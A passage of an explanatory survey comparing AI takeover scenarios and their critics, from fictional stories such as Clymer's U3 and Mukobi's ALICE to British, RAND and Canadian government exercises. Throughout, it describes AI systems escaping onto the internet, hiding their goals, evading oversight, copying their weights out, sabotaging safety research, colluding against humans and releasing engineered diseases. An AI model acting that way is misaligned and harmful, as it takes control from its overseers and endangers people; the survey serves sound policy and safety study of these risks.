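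By November 2026 about 100,000 copies are running. About 70 percent only try to earn money, mostly for the people who launched them, and 20 percent carry out cyberattacks and spying, using initial resources that states supplied. Another 3 percent have destructive goals, and the rest do all sorts of things. Governments could get rid of all the copies only by closing most data centres, which would cost too much, so they concentrate on the most harmful ones.

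By April 2027 there are about a million escaped AI systems, so the number has doubled roughly every six weeks. Most are now copies of Agent-2. After China steals that model, the American government uses it to conduct cyberwarfare autonomously, and it leaks within a month. Many countries make it a crime to pay escaped AI systems, and cloud companies have to check who their customers are. A movement of people and AI systems campaigns for AI rights, which 20 percent of people support.

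These copies can't take over the world, because they have too little computing power to improve themselves much. They matter because of how people react to them. The continual trouble they cause keeps governments willing to cooperate, so when Agent-4 escapes in October 2027, the superpowers work together sooner and more sincerely than in *AI 2027*. The world settles into two balanced "half-worlds" under a treaty that superintelligences oversee. In this story, people constantly see the medium-sized failures that Christiano feared might never come. But the leak of Agent-2 shows how such failures might also make things worse, because a government under attack may send out more dangerous systems of its own.

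### One escape in secret and one in public

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) is closer to the story of Sable. *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, a precursor to the later part of the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, summarises Clymer's story along with several other escape stories. A company called OpenEye trains an AI named U3 in the first half of 2025, and by October U3 writes almost all of the company's code. It gets past the company's oversight, gives a copy of itself to spies and slips unnoticed onto the internet from a badly secured server.

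The escaped copies would have trouble improving themselves with the few computers they have, but they work with the U3 still inside OpenEye, where the research continues. U3 stirs up a conflict between the United States and China, but not the full nuclear war it hoped for. In June 2026 it releases engineered diseases. It has already vaccinated criminal groups and cults that it can easily manipulate, and they help it rebuild industry while the rest of civilisation collapses. It offers the survivors vaccines if they surrender, and by the end of the year it has outlasted those who resist. U3 relies on human workers for a while, which gets around the shortage of robots that slows takeovers in other stories.

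In *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* (Mukobi, 2023), the AI escapes in full view. Safety researcher Gabriel Mukobi wrote the story quickly to imagine how AGI might arrive within about a year, and he expected most of his guesses to be wrong. The story is a conversation set in January 2025, in which a researcher briefs the director of a new government institute on the disaster.

Early in 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind learn to train language models to pursue any goal they can score with a number. In June, OpenAI's safety staff try to slow the company down but fail. In July, hackers, probably with Russian help, steal an earlier model. By August, DeepMind has automated half of its AI research and works twice as fast. If the automated part takes almost no time, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f), where f is the automated fraction, so automating 90 percent makes research 10 times as fast. In December,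 DeepMind's speed-up reaches dozens or even hundreds, which requires automating about 98 percent or more.

In one story, DeepMind announces on 26 December that its best model has escaped and is running in at least seven Google data centres. The AI, which calls itself ALICE, swindles people and attacks public infrastructure. The story breaks off as ALICE phones the President with demands. One reader thought an AI this clever would have stayed quiet until it could win. The researcher in the story suggests that ALICE may want to trade because it still needs computers and materials. If so, it is in much the same position as Veld's Agent-4, which also bargains because it can't be confident of winning.

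### A handover without an escape

*A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (Laine, 2025) covers fifteen years, and no AI turns against people in it. Several companies have similar models. By 2027 researchers know how to train a model to accept changes to its goals. An escaped AI would have few ways to get resources, because other AI systems already compete for every opportunity. Anthropic has superhuman AI researchers in 2028, but there is no intelligence explosion, because experiments need a lot of computing power and the AI systems are not much better than people at judging which research is worth doing.

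Robots change the world more than clever software does. By 2035 they do the work of about a billion people, and by 2040 the work of 4.5 trillion, which implies a doubling every five months. Governments no longer need their citizens for work, taxes or defence. North Korea lets much of its population starve. China's ruling party guarantees that at least a billion Han Chinese will always exist. The United States hands out local licences for robot services, so a man who owns ten plumbing robots can call himself a businessman while doing almost nothing.

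By 2040 people still own everything on paper but make almost no meaningful decisions, and they probably couldn't dismantle the AI bureaucracies if they tried. Whether this counts as a takeover is debatable, since each owner gave up control willingly and grew richer as a result. But billions of people who didn't own such property never had a choice. The outcome resembles the milder one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, with robots and national rivalry added.

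Readers disputed the slow pace. One calculated that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after AI automates research in Laine's story. Laine replied that AI research does become very fast, but that people hardly notice because few things are still held back by a lack of intelligence. Another reader asked how researchers could be sure that their training worked, since a model might recognise their tests and behave accordingly.

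### What the stories share

| Story | Automated research | Leading AI systems | First serious human mistake | Means of takeover | Fate of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veld | September 2027 | Four, later three | Companies adopt thinking that people can't read | Weapons in other countries' hands, then a deal | They keep the Earth and a quarter of space |
| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | 2027 | Two companies' models, and a million weaker copies | A developer openly releases a model that can copy itself | None succeeds outright | They live in two half-worlds under AI oversight |
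| Clymer | October 2025 | One | OpenEye trusts oversight that U3 can evade | War and disease | Vast numbers die and survivors surrender |
| Mukobi | August to December 2024 | At least three, one of which escapes | OpenAI overrules its safety staff | Fraud, manipulation and attacks on infrastructure | Left open |
| Laine | 2028 | Several | No single mistake | People gradually hand over decisions | Many live well, but almost none have a say |

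In all five stories, AI systems come to do most AI research, and companies or countries race one another. In every story but Laine's, someone steals or leaks a powerful model, which changes the course of events. In Veld's, Clymer's and Laine's stories, AI systems think in ways that people can't follow.

The authors read one another's work. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander named Laine and Clymer among those who had attempted something similar. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* drew ideas from a comparison of the escapes in Clymer's and Mukobi's stories and two older ones. Veld worked with the AI Futures Project and openly took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, after trying one ending without it and another in which it served many nations. Veld wondered whether the resemblance reflected a lack of imagination or something real about the problem. Because Veld borrowed the idea, its reappearance is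 hardly independent evidence that AI systems would make such a bargain.

Automated research is different because the authors had reasons to expect it apart from one another's stories. AI companies were already using their models to write code and said they hoped to automate more of their work. Automated research also appears in stories by people who disagree about almost everything that follows it. Laine and Clymer both expect AI to do most of the research at a leading company by 2028. In Clymer's story, the AI wins a war within about a year, while in Laine's it never needs to fight one.

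## Scenarios written in reply to fast takeover stories

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts most of the plot of *AI 2027* for the sake of argument, including that superhuman AI arrives on the story's schedule and turns against people. He disputes the ending, doubting that the AI could kill almost everyone so easily. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with the story from a much earlier point. They expect AI to change society over decades, with people deciding at each stage how much power to give it.

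### Buterin's case for defence

Buterin's main complaint is that the leading AI in *AI 2027* gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. He argues that because the story forecasts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, people should also have far better protection against disease by mid-2030, when the AI attacks.

The AI attacks with a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities until a chemical spray triggers them. Buterin estimates that filtered air and germ-killing ultraviolet light could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, instant warnings to infected people threefold, and even a crude boost to the airways' immune defences 1.5-fold. Together, these could cut it 18-fold. Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. With that reduction, the number would fall to about 0.83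 and the outbreak would die out.

The warnings work only if a test detects the disease, and the AI has designed its weapons to avoid notice. Without the warnings, each case would cause 2.5 more (15/6), and the outbreak would grow. Buterin therefore relies on sensors that pick up unfamiliar viral sequences in the environment, which PCR tests can't do because they detect only known sequences. His figures are also for existing diseases, and an AI could design a more contagious one.

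Buterin thinks people could install all this in time, given the pace the story assumes. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. He admits these measures wouldn't stop mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). He also doesn't expect people to fare well in a biological war. But a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a strong position to lose.

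This kind of deterrence would save lives but might not give people back control. If the risk of a messy war kept Consensus-1 from attacking, it could go on ruling the world, as it already does before the attack.

Buterin says the defences will work only if local authorities that the AI doesn't control run physical security, the AI can't hack everyone's defences at once, and it can't talk people out of defending themselves. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on what governments choose over the next few years, and argues that pessimists are too quick to give up on the others.

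Buterin concedes that he is more optimistic about cybersecurity than most experts. If only an attacker had a superintelligent bug-finder, the attacker would find many flaws, but developers with similar tools could remove the flaws before releasing their software. Some flaws would remain in unimportant programs and in programs whose makers had trouble specifying what they wanted. Buterin doesn't think the systems that keep people alive fall into either group. He argues that if a hundred million superintelligent copies can't make such systems secure, superintelligence must be much weaker than *AI 2027* supposes.

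To counter persuasion, Buterin wants people to have personal AI systems that run on their own devices and warn them of manipulation. An app in Taiwan already checks messages for scams and rumours. Giving everyone such a helper by 2030 would be very hard, but he thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the crucial decisions. If a superhuman AI then tried to persuade them, they would have an adviser only slightly less capable than that AI.

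### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular attack, including a biological one, but objected that the story doesn't contain one. He imagines that during 2028 the leading AI systems and their companies buy, join with or crush their competitors. The new medicines and security tools of 2029 then come almost entirely from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AI systems, which are misaligned and can leave out anything that would stop them. The President couldn't get a trustworthy adviser from DeepCent either, because its AI is also misaligned and American leaders wouldn't trust it anyway.

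He also distinguished between surviving the first attack and winning the war. France might have a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, but it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the American and Chinese economies.

Buterin largely concedes the point about rivals in his essay. He says defence is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so he opposes building a single dominant AI, even one that seems aligned, and thinks hostility to openly released models is becoming riskier. Kokotajlo agreed with him on both. They therefore disagree less about viruses than about whether a trustworthy AI will be close enough behind the leader when it matters.

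Kokotajlo thought six months behind the leader would probably be too far. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected that making an AI safe would delay a company by more than that. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies takeoff, replied in the comments that six months seemed fine, because building robots and factories takes years. He concluded that the world would be much safer even if only one company solved alignment, which is a reason not to merge all the companies. Who is right depends on how the leader wins. A rival six months behind has time to respond if the leader needs two years to build an army, but not if the leader can disable it within a few weeks through hacking or politics.

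Davidson also doubted that a misaligned AI could hold back defensive technology without being caught. OpenBrain's employees don't want to die, so they could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the AI's list left out a good idea, that would be evidence against it, and the employees could train it not to hold back again. Kokotajlo compared the employees' position to the public's position towards OpenAI. Outside experts could easily list ten ways for the company to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and OpenAI may well have adopted none of them, but nobody treats this as proof of bad intentions.

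Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, found the comparison too weak because a company has much more power over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company united in its distrust, but in his story the leadership trusts the AI and only some junior employees are afraid. Davidson's check takes little effort, and no one in the exchange explains why a worried company couldn't do it, though it would do little good if the company had stopped worrying.

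Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different doubt about relying on defensive AI. By mid-2025 some people had developed delusions while talking to chatbots, and he asked where the AI was that could talk them out of their delusions, and why nobody had built it beforehand. His example counts against assuming that such defences will arrive before the harm, though it doesn't show that they are impossible.

### Bargaining with a misaligned AI

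Having several leading AI systems might not prevent a takeover if they all joined forces. Finnveden thought several misaligned superintelligences would probably agree to overthrow humanity and divide what they gained. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people, since a single defector could expose all the others. AI systems that are plotting to break the law have less reason to believe one another than to believe promises people make through courts and laws they mean to uphold.

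Another commenter, GideonF, imagined an AI that helps people defeat two other AIs in return for 80 percent of all future resources. A three-way split with the other AIs would give it a third. If that split were certain, the AI should prefer the human offer whenever it thought the chance that people would keep their promise was above (1/3)/0.8, or about 42 percent. Davidson added that some AIs might want much less, and that a few people could provide it without the agreement of all humanity.

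Thane Ruthenis replied that people could neither verify nor enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, because any tools it gave them to do so would contain hidden faults. Finnveden favoured offering deals but thought it less than 50 percent likely that people would offer large shares, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Davidson granted that superintelligent systems would eventually become good at making useful deals and that people might not. They disagree partly about human competence, a question that facts about AI cannot settle.

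Kokotajlo suspected that events would be much less "clean" than in his own scenario, *AI 2027*, and could imagine a messy war instead of a single decisive attack. The group that wrote it had wanted to keep the plot simple and the word count low. He still thought people would probably lose a war against a superintelligence that the government and its own makers already trusted.

### AI as normal technology

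The Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they do expect large effects. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slow work of changing how people and organisations operate. Electric motors did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

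Developing a product can also take a long time when mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took over two decades because nobody could safely test an unreliable car on millions of streets.

In the decades Narayanan and Kapoor describe, AI becomes far more capable than it was in 2025, and people's work shifts towards instructing and supervising it. They compare this to factory workers' shift from manual work to monitoring machines. Better AI also makes its users more capable, so the relevant comparison is between an AI and people using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained human teams at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, Agent-5 in *AI 2027*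 loses one of its main advantages, though according to that story an ordinary lobbyist's skill would be enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI mainly by limiting what it can do, and they have little faith in perfecting its aims. In the usual argument about superintelligence, by contrast, nobody can keep a very capable AI from gaining power, so safety depends on giving it the right aims. They would give an AI access only to the data and tools its task requires. Automatic cut-offs would stop it if it crossed a set limit, simpler and more reliable systems would monitor it, and designers would make its actions reversible where they could. People wouldn't approve every step, because they would soon start approving everything without looking.

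"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that companies will keep AI under control mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did best, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. The paper concedes that social media went differently, partly because people find it hard to trace a harm to a particular product. Christiano's takeover stories are closer to the social media case, since people in them can't tell what is going wrong.

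Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They point out that a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly would be withdrawn from use long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. This is a good answer to the fear of an over-literal machine, but it doesn't address Agent-4, which knows what people want and behaves accordingly until they trust it. For that case they rely on detecting deception, which they regard as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help, and defences outside the model give them further chances to catch deception.

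The essay leaves out military AI, which it says needs a separate analysis, and this is an important omission for takeover stories. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project, argues that the pace depends on the most aggressive adopters, chiefly AI companies, governments and armed forces. A hospital may take years to approve a new tool, but an AI company can use its newest model at once. A company with a superintelligence can also use it to get past bureaucratic obstacles elsewhere. The reply also addresses the slow progress of self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so that slow progress may show only that current AI needs much more practice than people do.

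The two sides even disagree about how fast people were adopting AI in 2025. The AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cited a medical association's survey in which about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. They considered other common uses, such as transcribing notes, much less serious.

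### The restatement of November 2026

The *Guide* says that AI able to improve itself still wouldn't become superintelligent, because improving its own design wouldn't remove obstacles in the outside world. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens. At the time, they thought the field was nowhere close to it. That judgement now looks wrong, as companies such as Anthropic hand a growing share of AI development to their own systems.

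Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the question much more attention. They announce a research organisation called STABL, whose first agenda item is measuring progress towards self-improvement. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will still determine the speed of its effects. They also criticise people who want to slow AI down, arguing that many of them share the AI companies' belief that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

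They think most tests of automated research use tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI has advanced rapidly. They see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is useful evidence about what those agents could do, but it doesn't show how long the gap will last. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

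The restatement also treats alignment as one of many defences and argues that resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks, should become central. This approach can prevent a takeover only if people can still withhold power from an AI after it has automated much of the research. Kapoor and colleagues argue that laws, habits and institutions slow the adoption of AI, but they say much less about an AI company's internal use of its own models, where few of those obstacles exist.

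### The challenge to write an alternative

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario. It would need one page on defences that people could start building now, one on where events diverge from *AI 2027*, and up to three on how the misaligned systems fail to take over by 2035. He predicted that Buterin would have trouble with the dates, because nobody in the story can build the protective advisers until 2028, and by then Agent-5 may already be undermining anyone who tries. Kokotajlo also asked Davidson for a similar five-page story about deals with AI.

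The AI Futures Project also pressed Narayanan and Kapoor for a concrete picture of 2035 or 2045, but they declined. In the *Guide* they say that 2027 will look much like 2025, and that detailed scenarios make sense only to people who already share the *AI 2027* team's assumptions. In their view, a technology's social effects depend on choices people haven't made yet and are much harder to predict than its technical progress. Their refusal is consistent with that view, but it leaves readers unable to check, event by event, how ordinary institutions would stop a system like Agent-4.

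The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, published two detailed scenarios that run to 2035, with advice from Buterin and others. In one, people get many of the benefits of advanced AI from tools, without building AGI. This requires every leading company and country to hold back from building it. The other scenario follows Buterin's d/acc programme, in which many groups develop technology in parallel and give priority to defence. It requires power to stay spread out while defences catch up. The institute presented both scenarios as starting points for criticism, without predicting or endorsing either, and offered $5,000 in prizes for comments on related forecasting questions.

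StanislavKrym, a commenter on Buterin's essay, sketched a branch in which OpenBrain and its rivals each build a version of Agent-3 and the versions do research together. If one of them cared about people, it could pass that concern on to the next model or warn its makers. As evidence that several companies would remain about equally advanced, StanislavKrym noted that three of them had released models within three months that began to make progress on the same difficult reasoning test. This supports the story's assumption of close competition, but not its more important assumption that one of the AI systems cares about people. Another commenter, abramdemski, pointed out that similar training could also make all the companies' systems fail in the same way.

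Steven Veld's branch of *AI 2027*, published six months after Buterin's essay, comes closest to meeting Kokotajlo's challenge, though Veld didn't write it for that purpose. In it, Elaris Labs is the close and trustworthy rival that Buterin's argument requires, but people still have to give up most of space.

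## Loss of control in government and think-tank scenarios

Like Shell's planners, official foresight teams mostly write several contrasting futures instead of one detailed story such as *AI 2027*. They usually don't say how likely each future is. In 2025 and 2026, British and Canadian officials, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and the American research organisation RAND worked on AI scenarios or crisis exercises. These differ in how far the loss of human control goes. One British scenario ends with a misaligned AI already running critical systems. RAND asked officials and analysts to respond to a simulated attack by AI agents, and two researchers at a Canadian think tank wrote a scenario that ends in human extinction.

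### The British scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates five scenarios that the British government's scientific advisers developed in 2023. They began with five questions that were important and hard to answer: how capable AI would become, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. For each question they described two extreme but plausible answers for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. They compared every answer with every other and discarded the combinations that didn't make sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most varied and informative.

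For the update, the team added a sixth question, about jobs, and rewrote all the stories. The team scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every question. A security score of 5 means that AI systems act as people intend and remain under human control. Even a capability score of 1 means that AI is substantially better than it was in 2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Security | Human control in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
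| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | AI agents sometimes surprise their operators, for instance by deleting emails |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Rogue systems gather resources and evade shutdown |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Systems generally act as intended, but countries struggle to enforce safety rules worldwide |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Systems generally obey, but people overrule them less and less |
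| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | The leading system hides its goals and controls critical systems |

In Open Frontier, AI is still worse than skilled people at open-ended work, but operators occasionally lose control of it through misalignment, sabotage or failures that spread between agents. The escaped systems run vast numbers of copies and cause service outages, much as in the *Rogue Replication Timeline*.

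Take-Off is closer to *AI 2027*. From 2029 the leading AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work. The top American companies have merged into a partnership with the government, and China is close behind. The leading system picked up the goal of resisting human control during training. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy its weights to an outside server, but such incidents look isolated, the fixes seem to work, and the people in charge are too worried about the race to take the concerns seriously. The AI secretly sabotages research that could limit it, and people approve recommendations they struggle to understand.

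The story stops there, followed by a short outlook to 2040 in which AI systems might try to gain power by disrupting infrastructure, using dangerous science or persuading powerful people, and in the most extreme case this could threaten human existence. The outlook doesn't explain what would set off an attack or whether anyone could still switch the system off.

This is partly deliberate, because the authors leave out any action by the British government so that departments can add their own and see what difference it makes. They suggest working backwards from a future the government wants, testing a policy in all five futures, or adding an unexpected shock. These methods suit a policy on retraining workers, since the scenarios describe the job market in some detail. But to test an emergency plan against Take-Off, a department would need to know how much time it had and which systems it could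 still trust, and the scenario doesn't include those details.

The only one of the five scenarios with AI far above human level has the worst possible security score, so departments can't see how their plans would work if such AI remained under control. They also can't see what would happen if people lost control of AI about as capable as an average person.

### RAND's robot insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran over two months starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

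The exercise opens with a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players don't know who is responsible until a week later in the game, when they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and started taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

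In the first half, the players struggled mainly because the right response depended on who had attacked. They wanted to mobilise forces to prevent a move against Taiwan if it was China, but they needed China's help to lock down networks within days if it was a rogue AI. They couldn't do both, and they had no quick way to identify the attacker. They therefore looked for steps useful in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres the attacker might have taken over.

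RAND's players also couldn't work out how to shut down only the dangerous machines. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown with the many companies involved. Players in the Washington game based on *AI 2027* needed months to shut down an AI everywhere, but RAND's players didn't even have a list of what to shut down, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general categories of critical infrastructure.

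In the second half, every group wanted to strike back at the AI, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. The two sessions that discussed the public's role did not reach agreement. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, and others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the phone and data networks it would need to organise any response.

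The players asked for teams that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, backup systems for essential services, secure communications, and a private channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI. These requests are useful evidence of what experienced people would find missing in such a crisis, but not of whether the measures would work, because RAND scripted the AI's behaviour in advance. In the AI Futures Project's games, someone plays the AI and can respond to what the other players do.

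The exercise also begins after the escape, so the players never have to decide whether to keep using a profitable system that might be misaligned, the decision that separates the two endings of *AI 2027*. RAND plans to repeat the exercise with some of the missing abilities in place, such as rapid identification of the attacker. If the new groups made faster or better decisions than the first four, RAND would have some reason to recommend one measure over another.

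The robot insurgency scenario is part of a large series of RAND games. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, and the *"Day After" AGI Games* page now reports hundreds. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), one of the newer reports, covers AI and biological risk. It proposes better biological surveillance and early warning, which Buterin also wanted as a defence against the attack in *AI 2027*.

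### A Canadian workshop on superintelligence

In March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives attended a one-day workshop in Ottawa. The hosts were the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) combines five possible rates of AI progress, two levels of human control, and one, two or many leading developers. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose five of the 30 resulting combinations for the workshop, preferring extreme futures that governments had neglected.

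In two of the five scenarios, people control superintelligence, and the danger is war between those who have it or permanent rule by the only one who does. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider such control highly unlikely if superintelligence arrives soon, but they include it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. The British scenarios leave this possibility out.

In the Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence) scenario, careful companies lose the race to reckless ones, and by 2030 nobody can control the resulting AI. The AI needs people at first, so it hires, threatens or persuades them to work for it. It pretends to be on their side, gives them useful technology, and either sabotages rival AI projects or makes a deal with them. Once robot factories can build more robot factories, it no longer needs people. It kills or disempowers humanity by whatever means is most reliable,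 then takes apart the Earth and other planets to build computers and collect the sun's energy.

This scenario has a much more complete ending than the British one, but it leaves out most of the middle. It gives no dates after 2030 and doesn't follow any particular government's attempt to respond. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also skip the stage at which AI roughly equals humans, because they expect superintelligence to follow almost immediately. In most detailed takeover stories, people have their last good chance to stop the AI during that stage. The scenario also isn't independent support for those stories, since the report cites *AI 2027*, Clymer's story, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

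The participants who discussed Rogue ASI thought events would move faster than governments could decide. They considered destroying electronics worldwide with electromagnetic pulses but recognised that this would cause mass starvation. They proposed disconnected computer networks, stockpiles, paper-based backup systems and trained civilian brigades. Most of all, they wanted an international agreement to keep such an AI from being built. One participant said the preparations would also be useful in other disasters, just as wheelchair ramps also help people with prams.

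The workshop was less useful for comparing dangers. Some participants who discussed a controllable superintelligence held by China called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen", even though everyone may die in the Rogue ASI scenario. The report lists the risks of each future separately, so it doesn't show which risks deserve the most money and attention.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their recommendations into "no regrets" policies, which would help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. The first group includes protecting whistleblowers and tracking AI incidents. The second includes being able to stop anyone in the world from building a superintelligence until there is enough evidence that people can control it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments may need to pursue both kinds at once, because the stakes are high and the costs modest. But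 a government can't fully carry out every bet, even if it prepares for all of them, because some conflict. For example, Cass-Beggs and da Mota would remove regulations that slow adoption if AI progress stalls, but would consider international limits on how far countries automate if AI approaches human level.

### What counts as losing control

These scenarios also differ on how capable an AI has to be before people can lose control of it. The Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian security research group, treats loss of control as the one major AI risk that can't arise until AI surpasses human intelligence. In Open Frontier, people lose control of AI that is still worse than they are at much important work. RAND set its exercise only 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume that technology had otherwise changed little.

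The disagreement is partly about what "loss of control" means. An AI agent that evades shutdown for a week is out of control, but it hasn't taken over the world, and governments could reasonably prepare for such an escape without believing in a takeover. The safety organisation Apollo Research points out that the term now appears in a California law and in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, though policymakers have no shared, practical definition of it. So two governments might sign an agreement to report any loss of control and then report quite different things.

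The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) offers a scale of warning levels instead of a story. At level 5, the means of control have broken down, attempts to correct the AI fail, and few ways remain to contain large-scale harm. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, which would give officials time to watch for earlier signs. Such a scale is less useful against an AI that behaves well until it can win, as Sable and Agent-4 do.

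### Planning and scoring without probabilities

Officials can justify some measures without knowing how likely each future is. Better protection against cyberattacks, for example, would help in all five British scenarios. Measures that would help only in a takeover are harder to judge. Suppose an emergency shutdown system costs £2 billion and would prevent £200 billion of damage, but only in a future like Take-Off. It is worth building if the chance of that future is above 2/200, or 1 percent. A minister can't tell from the British scenarios whether the chance is that high. A careless reader might also assume that each of the five has a 20 percent chance.

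Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments would be irresponsible to ignore human-level AI or superintelligence even if the chance of it arriving within five years were only 5 percent. The argument is reasonable, but readers can easily miss that it is conditional. The Network for Strategic Analysis reports that the Ottawa exercise concluded governments must prepare for human-level or superhuman systems "within five years", without mentioning that the report presents their arrival by then only as a possibility. The organisers picked these futures because they were extreme and neglected, so their choice isn't evidence that the futures are likely.

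Scenarios without probabilities are also hard to prove wrong. In the OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) draw on expert interviews, published research and past trends to describe four futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They define each future by what AI can do, and they couldn't rule out any of the four using evidence up to October 2025. By 2030, AI might therefore be anywhere from roughly its 2025 level to better than humans at most things, and hardly any outcome would fall outside that range.

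Individual scenarios can still turn out wrong. AI has already advanced well past the level at which it stalls in the OECD's first scenario. This doesn't damage the OECD's credibility, because it never said the stall was likely. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) likewise presents its four scenarios as tools, not predictions.

The British team couldn't simply assign a probability to each scenario, because the scenarios overlap and the real future may combine parts of several. But it could forecast specific events within them, such as whether a company will report by 2030 that one of its AI systems tried to copy its weights to an outside server. Readers could later check those forecasts, and government departments would still have several scenarios to plan for.

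## How fast AI research could speed itself up

The crisis in *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up algorithmic progress 50-fold by September 2027. In Laine's story, AI also takes over the research, but no intelligence explosion follows. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human institutions to slow the effects either way. Forecasters can now compare these views with measurements, since AI companies have handed much of their programming to AI.

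### The feedback loop and what could slow it

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, it acquires research taste, the judgement needed to choose worthwhile experiments and learn from them. In the third, AI does all the research, so each improvement produces a better researcher, which may find the next improvement sooner.

Each generation of AI will develop the next one sooner only if discoveries don't get harder too quickly. Suppose each generation does research 1.5 times as fast as the last, but each new generation takes 1.3 times as much work to build as the one before. The time between generations then shrinks to 1.3/1.5, or about 87 percent, of its previous length at each step, and progress accelerates. If each new generation instead takes 1.8 times as much work, the time between generations grows by 20 percent at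 each step, and progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

Limited computing power may also hold research back, as it does in Laine's story, because faster programming doesn't speed up the chips that run experiments. If experiments took up 40 percent of a project's time, the project could go at most 2.5 times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. Good judgement can ease this limit, because a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them.

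Judgement is harder to measure than programming. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, produces the best-known measurements of time horizons. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50 percent time horizon about 20 times higher on big programming jobs whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks. It puts the horizon two or three times lower on randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies than on METR's. Much research is harder to check, because people often find out whether an idea was good only after using a lot of computing power to test it.

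### A curve that reaches infinity

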